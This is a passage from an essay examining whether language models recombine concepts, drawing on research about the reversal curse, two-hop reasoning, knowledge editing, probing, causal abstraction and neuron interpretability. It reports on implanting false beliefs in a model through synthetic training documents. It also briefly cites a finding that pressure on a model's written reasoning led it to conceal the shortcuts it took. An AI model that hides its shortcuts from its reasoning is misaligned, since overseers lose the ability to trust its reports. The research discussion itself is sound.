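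GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. But Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

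The models could work out the reverse of a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when it was only in their weights. If the prompt states that Barrington directed the film, a model can output her name when asked who directed it, because attention can retrieve the name from earlier in the text.

One likely cause of the reversal curse is next-token training. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains a model to get from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.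 In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small standard model's success from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data, so next-token training doesn't make reversal impossible.

A model can learn to give the reverse answer without storing the fact in a more unified way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. On the invented celebrities, models trained with these methods correctly answered 86.4% and 45.0% of the reversed questions. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name the reversed question asked for.

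Coda-Forno and colleagues then found that the models' activations for each fact were far from those for its reverse. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from the activations, to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. For one of the two methods, the probe couldn't tell this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. They concluded that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, like the English–French and French–English halves of a bilingual dictionary. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries may still exist.

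### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that transformers fail to bind together different representations of the same thing. A model forms a representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write her name. If these two representations have too little in common, learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone won't help the model answer a question that begins with Mary.

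Wang and Sun tested this with transformers trained on invented facts. In one version, they represented each person with a single vector instead of a name. The models were trained on some facts in both directions and others in only one, and then had to supply the missing direction. Their average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, where the right answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on. But when they gave people two-part names, which the models had to read and write as tokens, accuracy was 0.0%.

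Names that overlap cause a further problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Let *a* and *b* be a model's representations of two people, and let *α* and *β* be the activations that their names produce just before the last matrix that forms those representations. Let *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) be the changes to *a* and *b* that would most reduce the model's errors. If training adjusts only that matrix, with a step of size *η*, the change to *a* is

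change in *a* = *η* × [(*α* · *α*) × *g*(*a*) + (*α* · *β*) × *g*(*b*)]

The dot products measure how much the activations overlap. If the names produce separate activations, *α* · *β* is zero and each person gets the right correction. If *α* · *α* is 1 and *α* · *β* is 0.3, 30% of the correction meant for Tom Jones also ends up in the representation of Tom Smith.

A model that predicted representations of people instead of their names did much better, and adding a layer that kept similar names apart improved it further. These results support the diagnosis, but the fixes can't be applied directly to ordinary text because they depended on knowing in advance where the representations would form and that each name belonged to only one person.

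The reversal curse need not violate the generality constraint. The constraint concerns whether a thinker can think that Hawthorne directed Barrington's film, not whether the right name comes to mind when somebody mentions the film. A thinker can have thoughts about a film without recalling every fact about it. People have a milder form of the same trouble with the alphabet, since most can say what follows Q more quickly than what precedes it. Similarly, a printed phone book makes it easy to find Barrington's number but very slow to find whose number it is, even though any name in the book could appear beside any number.

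If Wang and Sun's explanation is right, it is stronger evidence against representational recombination than one-way recall is. A model that has one state for Barrington when it reads about her and an unrelated one when it is about to name her lacks the common state that the working definition requires. A person with separate states for a woman's face and her name can usually still connect what they know about her, but the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied seem to have learned the two directions as separate entries.

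A better test of the constraint would include both candidates in the question, for example "Did Daphne Barrington or Uriah Hawthorne direct the film?" The model would then have to use the fact but wouldn't have to recall the name. If it still did no better than chance, poor recall of names would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Two steps without written reasoning

To name the capital of the country where Tamsin Orrell works, a model has to connect Orrell to Iceland and Iceland to Reykjavik. If it has to answer immediately, without writing "Iceland" first, it must represent Iceland internally and use that representation to look up the capital, which it learned in a different context.

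Real facts make this hard to test, because a model may have read the combined answer somewhere. It might link the song "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono without first working out that the performer was John Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. (This Evans is the AI researcher Owain Evans, not the philosopher.)

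They taught four models, including GPT-4o, both facts in each pair, but in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, the models had to combine the facts themselves. The models could recall the separate facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They did well when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay.

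In other versions of the experiment, the models could sometimes combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. They got some two-step questions right if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Another version paired an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. Across many such questions, the model knew the real fact about 65% of the time and answered the two-step question correctly about 20% of the time, so it seems to have combined the facts in about a third of the cases where it knew both. No earlier text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence that the model combined the facts internally, though not reliably.

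Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found one cause of failure by looking inside a small transformer. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the model on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step combinations of 95% of the facts, so the other 5% always appeared alone. By about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data but got at most 9.2% of new combinations of the 95% right. With about fifty times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. The transformer that learned division modulo 97 showed the same delayed improvement, known as grokking. On combinations of the other 5%, Wang and Yue's model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

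The difference comes from where the model stored the facts. Its lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on a representation of the entity that links the two facts. Its upper layers then used that representation to look up the second fact. A transformer runs its layers once, in order, so the upper layers can't look up a fact stored only in the lower ones. The model had therefore stored an extra copy, in its upper layers, of the facts that training used as a second step. Training never used the 5% that way, so nothing in training led the model to copy them.

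Wang and colleagues also explain why the model eventually stopped relying on memorised combinations. In one of their settings, the training data had about 7.2 combinations for each fact in the 95%. Memorising everything would take about 314,000 entries, 40,000 for the facts and nearly 274,000 for the combinations. Storing each fact at most twice takes no more than 80,000 entries, and training gradually favours the solution that needs less storage. Training therefore encouraged the model to use the same stored facts for different questions, but only as far as the training questions required. A person who could say where Hay was born when asked about Hay by name, but never when asked about Russ's wife, would not have an ordinary concept of Hay.

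The same kind of model did generalise to new facts when it had to compare two entities. A comparison also uses two facts, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other, so the model can do both at once. The difficulty therefore comes from using one result to find another, rather than from combining facts in general. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that models fail when the second step falls outside those practised in training, even if they have learned both facts. It suggests running the same layers repeatedly, which would make facts in the lower layers available again.

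Storing facts in the right layers may not be enough in a large model. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still did no better than chance. If storage order had been the only problem, about half of the original questions should have worked because their facts happened to be in the right order, and the new arrangement should have fixed most of the rest. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether large models look up facts in the same order as the steps in a question.

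Balesni and colleagues suspect that the state a model uses to write "Hay" as an answer is a poor starting point for looking up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse in a similar way. This might also explain why questions about Scala were easier. Scala is the answer in many ordinary texts and the subject of many others, so the model had far more chances to connect the two roles than it had with Hay.

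Newer models correctly answer many more two-step questions without writing anything first. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts unlikely to appear together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

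These scores are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt had no official way to switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but a small chance remains that some reasoning went undetected. Even so, the improvement over GPT-4 suggests that the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of language models. Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests.

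### Correcting a fact

Correcting a fact is a stricter test than adding one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing a model's answer about the US president from Biden to Trump. The model's answer about the first lady should change too, but not its answers about the country's capital or currency.

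Most editing methods look for the weights that seem to store a fact and adjust them. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark and found that these methods often failed to update related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a typical failure in which an edit gives Alice a new father, whose spouse is Mary, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. However, a father's spouse isn't always the child's mother, so keeping Rose could be sensible. Researchers therefore have to decide which consequences follow from an edit before scoring a model on them.

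*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 RippleEdits changes about well-known subjects. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 50% on questions that used the edited fact as the first step, but was zero for all three methods when the edited fact was the second step. One possible reason, based on Wang and colleagues' small transformer, is that an edit may change one copy of a fact while the second step uses another. But the zeros could also mean that there were few usable questions of this type.

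When an edit doesn't spread, either the model stores the consequences separately or the edit has changed an answer without changing the stored fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the editing method is often the cause. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: stating the fact in the prompt, editing the weights directly, or training the model on 40,000 varied documents that treated the fact as true.

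One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks didn't mention the false temperature. When the researchers put false facts in the prompt or in training documents, the model often gave answers that fit them. Direct edits mostly didn't have this effect. Since the same model could draw distant consequences from a new fact, the failure of direct edits doesn't show that it had stored each consequence separately.

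This experiment is still far from Evans's case, in which a speaker learns one sentence and understands nine others. The 40,000 documents came from a long description of a world in which the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned some of them directly. The oven task is better evidence than the general questions about baking, because writing software is very different from continuing a news article or a textbook.

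The document-trained models also defended most of their false beliefs in an argument, while models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave them up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a model on documents while stating the fact in the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when challenged repeatedly.

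Giving up a false belief is not a failure to recombine, since the constraint doesn't require belief. In one of Slocum and colleagues' cases, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. The model could clearly use the idea in both tasks, but it lacked a stable view about whether the law was true.

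### Writing the middle step down

Balesni and colleagues' models couldn't immediately give the birthplace of Russ's spouse, but could after writing the spouse's name, Hay. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model reads the same token, with the same starting vector, as in any other sentence about Hay, so it can begin the second lookup at its first layer. Writing the name therefore avoids both suspected problems, because the model no longer has to find the second fact in its upper layers or start from the internal state that it used to write "Hay".

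Written reasoning might also help with reversed questions. If a model can't name the director of a film, it could list directors and check what each one made, as a person might run through the alphabet to find the letter before Q. This would work only if something other than the film's title led the model to list the right director.

If the network succeeds only with the text it has written, should we count the two together as the thinker? The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can include things outside the head. In their example, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook for addresses. They thought the notebook could play the same role for him as memory does for other people.

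A model's transcript is in some ways a better candidate for being part of a mind than Otto's notebook. The model writes its own reasoning and has access to all of it when it produces each word. In a standard transformer, everything carried over from one word to the next could be recomputed from the text so far. People also need time to put two facts together, so it would be odd to judge what the model can think only by what it does before its first word. The transcript also has constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's strict sense, because the token "Hay" is physically part of every sentence in which it appears.

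A transcript can help a model use one step to reach another, but recording a sentence won't help if the network can't combine a name with a property when it reads them together.

This objection seems right about simple thoughts, but it doesn't settle who does the reasoning in a longer chain. A person who needs paper for long multiplication still does the multiplication if she understands the steps. Similarly, if the network can understand "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", it seems reasonable to credit the network and its transcript together with working out where Russ's spouse was born.

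The case is weaker if something other than the written words leads to the answer. Greenblatt found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after a question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%, although the numbers contained no information about the answer. They presumably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Written reasoning may also leave out what a model is doing. In a small Google training run, part of the safety work behind *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the finding that the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

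A researcher can check whether a model relies on a written step by changing it. For example, she could replace "Hay" in the transcript with another character's name. If the model then gives that character's birthplace, it is using the name in the transcript. If it still answers "Showing", it has probably found the answer some other way. Balesni and colleagues' models could hardly have done so for separately trained facts, since they did no better than chance without the written step. A model that answers correctly with or without the written step is harder to judge, because it may be combining the facts internally and writing the middle step only as an explanation.

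## When a pattern in the activations counts as a representation

If Russ is married to Hay and a model names the birthplace of Russ's spouse without first writing "Hay", the answer alone doesn't show whether the model represented Hay internally. Researchers can look for Hay in the activations, but activations contain so many numbers that some pattern will match almost anything. Researchers therefore need a standard for when a pattern represents Sally before they claim that one representation of her occurs in both "Sally is short" and "Sally is tall".

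### What a probe can read

The usual starting point is a probe. To look for shortness, a researcher could run a language model on 2,000 sentences about people, half of whom are short, and record the vector at the end of each sentence. She trains the probe on 1,500 of these vectors, labelled "short" or "not short", and tests it on the other 500. The language model's own weights don't change. The simplest probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results:

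*P*(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The rest of the formula turns the total into a probability.

If the probe labels 97% of the test vectors correctly, the vectors must contain information that distinguishes sentences about short people from the others. But the probe may have done most of the computation needed to tell them apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. It could recover the words of the sentence and then determine from them who is short.

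Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving probes a nonsense task alongside a real one. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model built on recurrent networks. The nonsense task, which they call a control task, gave every word a random tag, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

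| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is hardly more accurate than the linear one, but it learns randomly assigned labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also tested a network that used ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from ELMo's training. But the selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when applied to ELMo.

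*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for a control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective method in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. It seems safer to treat it only as evidence that the probe isn't relying on memorised words.

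*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 original probes in the main experiments did better than their counterparts.

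The most likely shortcuts in a test of recombination are the names and the word "short". A researcher could train the probe on sentences about Mary, Tom and fifty other people, then test it on sentences about Sally that describe her height in different words. If the probe still works, the activations mark shortness similarly regardless of who is short, as the second condition of the working definition requires.

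### Information, use and error

Even a perfect probe can detect something the model never uses. Suppose one unit in a network is 1 when a sentence describes a short person and 0 otherwise, but every weight leading out of the unit is zero. A probe could read shortness from the unit without error, yet removing the unit would not change the network's answers.

Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation, but Harding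 uses the word for something that helps to explain what a system does.

A probe can show that the first condition holds. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known, and a probe's average loss puts a limit on the second quantity:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

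If half the people in the sentences are short, the uncertainty about whether a person is short is one bit without the activations. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences would show that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about whether a person is short.

To test whether a model uses information, Harding proposes removing it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, and removing what one probe detects might leave the same information in another form. Harding therefore proposes making every plausible probe less certain. A plausible probe is one that might resemble what the later layers do. Harding suggests that it should be linear and no larger than necessary, but allows that further research could change these requirements.

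Removing one piece of information without disturbing others is also hard. Harding uses the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, should complete it with "waves", not "wave". If BERT uses the fact that "man" is singular, removing information about grammatical number should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the result would be ambiguous if the removal also destroyed BERT's information about which noun is the subject.

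In Harding's example of misrepresentation, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires a state that normally occurs with verbs and leads BERT to treat a word as a verb, but that occurred here with a noun. A researcher could test this by replacing that state with the one BERT has for nouns and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

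Evans's constraint also requires that error be possible. A model's state for shortness must be able to occur when Sally is tall, and must then lead to the conclusions that would follow if she were short.

### Swapping part of a calculation

Removing information from a model's activations can show that the model uses it. To learn how, researchers can use causal abstraction, which tests whether the model carries out a particular algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the activations, then check whether changing that part affects the model's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

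Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*. She could test this in six steps:

1. Write down the algorithm: *S* = *x* + *y*, then answer = *S* + *z*.
2. Propose a map from its variables to the activations. For example, *S* might correspond to one unit in the middle layer.
3. Run the network on a base input of 1, 2 and 3. The answer is 6.
4. Run it on a source input of 4, 5 and 9. The answer is 18, and according to the algorithm *S* is 9. Record the unit's activation.
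5. Run the base input again, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Steps 3 to 6 are an interchange intervention. The predicted answer, 12, is wrong for both inputs, so random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce it. Other algorithms lead to other predictions. For example, if the unit held *y* + *z* instead, the output after the swap would be 1 + 14 = 15. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the output matches the prediction. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy.

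A network may spread *S* over many units. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns where to make the swap. It applies a reversible function to a layer's activations, reserves part of the result for *S*, swaps that part, and reverses the function. Training adjusts the function so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In the original method, the function is a rotation or reflection, so *S* always corresponds to a set of directions in the activations.

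For Evans's constraint, the variables would be the common states *s*(*a*) and *s*(*F*) from the working definition, so a researcher could replace the state for Sally with the state for Mary in the same way.

### Maps that do the work

Geiger and colleagues' method allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without some limit on the maps the test becomes trivial, because under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that in every layer some set of activations would produce each possible output. Other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

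The addition example shows why this happens. After the swap, the map has to turn "*S* = 9, *z* = 3" back into activations. If the map can be as complicated as we like, it can do the addition itself and output any activations that make the network print 12, even if the network never produces them by adding 9 and 3.

Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. They used stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly, even though those models couldn't do the task. It also fitted trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though less well.

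This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network encodes in some other way, as recent evidence suggests some networks do. But if they allow any map at all, a perfect score is no evidence about the network.

One response is to insist on simple maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Some linear maps also scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

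A tiny network shows another way that a linear map can mislead. Suppose its middle layer has two units, *u* = *x* + *y* + *z* and *v* = *x* + *y* − *z*, and its output is *u*. A researcher could map *S* to (*u* + *v*)/2, which equals *x* + *y*, and the other variable to (*u* − *v*)/2, which equals *z*. For the base input of 1, 2 and 3, *u* is 6 and *v* is 0. Swapping in *S* = 9 while keeping *z* = 3 changes *u* to 12 and *v* to 6, so the network outputs 12, as predicted. Every other swap works too. Yet the network adds all three numbers at once and never uses *v*. The researcher can discover this by deleting *v*, which makes it impossible to recover *x* + *y* from the layer but doesn't change the network's answers.

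A map fixed in advance can't learn the task. The simplest such map matches variables with individual units. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a small network that compared pairs of inputs, this generally gave the lowest scores. A high score would be much more convincing than a low one, which is hard to interpret because the algorithm may be wrong or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

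Researchers could instead require a learned map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on stories with one set of names, and it did badly on stories with other names. Evans's constraint gives an independent reason for this test, because the constraint applies to everyone the model can represent, not only Juana and Kristi.

Success on new inputs is still not quite enough, because a flexible map could learn to add from a few thousand examples and then work on new numbers even if the network couldn't add. A good experiment would therefore fit a simple map to some names and properties and test it on others without further training. It should also repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the map does equally well there, the result reflects the map rather than what the trained network learned.

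*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) explains why such comparisons are necessary. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, causal analyses and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For a model that seems to recombine, an obvious alternative is that it stores each sentence about Sally separately.

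### Neurons, directions and dictionary features

Researchers also have to decide which parts of the activations to match with a thing or a property. One candidate is the neuron, a single unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Another candidate is a direction, which is more general because it can combine the activity of any number of neurons.

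For several years, many researchers thought that neurons were the wrong unit. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) noted that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to fold several unrelated concepts into each neuron. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

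activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

The entries in this dictionary are often called features. They may be easier to understand than neurons, but they depend on the second network as well as the first. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations. If so, a dictionary could reconstruct the activations accurately from features the model doesn't use.

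Neurons have recently regained support as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model with MLP neurons can be as sparse as describing it with dictionary features. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have expanded from one job into a neighbouring one.

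These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds to the Titanic, to sea voyages in general and to steam engines could have one job or three. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct test. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model and gave the descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

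In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That consistency would help satisfy the working definition, which requires a state for Sally that later processing can use in the same way in every sentence about her.

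If neurons are good units, using them also makes the problem Sutter and colleagues raise less serious. The network's architecture determines its neurons, so a researcher who assigns each variable to particular neurons has much less freedom than one who trains a map. She still chooses which neurons to use, and some of the millions available will fit by chance, so she should test her choice on new names and properties too.

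A readable neuron isn't necessarily a complete representation of anything. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although this was a smaller share of the model's neurons. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

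Under Evans's constraint, the common state for Sally or for shortness could be a single neuron, a direction, a group of neurons, or several dimensions that work together, as two numbers specify a point on a circle. Its form matters less than the level of detail at which researchers look for it. Cammarata reports that a small vision network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger version has many neurons for specific kinds of car. Someone who examined these neurons one at a time might conclude that the larger network had no common state for cars, even if later layers responded to all of them in the same way. So researchers should choose units by their effects on later processing, not only by how easy they are to label.

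### Words and the things they name

A model could pass all these tests even if its states for "Sally" and "short" represented only the words, not a girl or her height. It could keep track of which word goes with which, and what people usually write next, by recombining internal representations of text alone.

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows how easily this could happen. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is consistent if its function is to add the name "John". But nobody who had an Idea of the Gospel's author, in Evans's sense, would confuse him with a program. This neuron doesn't distinguish the two, though other parts of the model may.

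Harding's conditions don't settle whether a pattern represents Sally's height, because they concern properties of a model's inputs, such as whether a word is a noun. Sally's height is a fact about the world, and Harding deliberately leaves open how a model's states could come to be about the world. Some philosophers think a state's function within the model could account for much of its meaning. Others add that the state must have the right causal connection to the thing it represents, or that the model's task must involve the world.

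Experiments can still partly distinguish the two possibilities by changing either the words or the thing they describe while keeping the other the same. The table shows the expected results for a state that occurs when a model reads "Sally is short".

| New input | State for the word "short" | State for being a short person |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally is the smallest girl in her class" | Absent | Present |
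| "Sally is short of money" | Present | Absent |
| "Sally est petite" (the French for "Sally is short") | Absent | Present |
| A photograph of a girl who can't reach a shelf | Absent | Present |
| A photograph of the printed word "short" | Present | Absent |

A single comparison would prove little, since a model could activate its state for the word "short" whenever it read a close synonym, because the two often appear in similar sentences. The second and fifth rows help rule this out because they keep the word and remove the short person. Real states may also fall between the two columns. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also the paraphrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

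Translation is stronger evidence than paraphrase because two languages may share few words. But a model could link "short" to the French "petite" as a bilingual dictionary does, without representing height. Images are better evidence because a photograph of a short girl can contain no words. A summary on the LessWrong page *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that dictionary features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same subject in different languages and in both text and images. A feature that responds to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is unlikely to represent only the English phrase.

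A pattern in the activations might still only label a picture with the right word. To test this, a researcher could copy the pattern from a run with a photograph into a run with text, then ask questions whose answers depend on the thing itself. If the pattern represents being short, copying it from a photograph of a short girl should make the model predict that Sally will need a stool. Copying it from a control photograph of the word "short" on a sign should not have this effect. If both photographs change the answer in the same way, the pattern probably represents the word.

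These tests work better for properties and famous landmarks than for Sally, whom the model may know only from one prompt. In her case, a researcher could write a prompt about two girls named Sally, one tall and one short, and refer to each by where she sits in the classroom. Because they share a name, a state that represents only the word "Sally" isn't enough to tell which girl needs the stool.

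## Swapping one represented element for another

An interchange intervention can show whether a model uses the same representation of Texas in different questions. If it does, replacing that representation with the one for California should change each answer to match. Researchers have tried such swaps with places, words, tasks and programming languages. Many of the swaps worked, but over a far narrower range than the generality constraint covers.

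### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might link Dallas directly with Austin because the two often appear together in text.

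To find out, the researchers trained a second network whose features stand in for Haiku's MLP neurons. They then worked in six steps:

1. They ran the prompt and recorded which features became active.
2. They labelled the features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand. This gave them groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
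3. They traced how the groups affect one another. "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin".
4. They suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Without "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Without "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" hardly changed.
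5. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and recorded the features for California.
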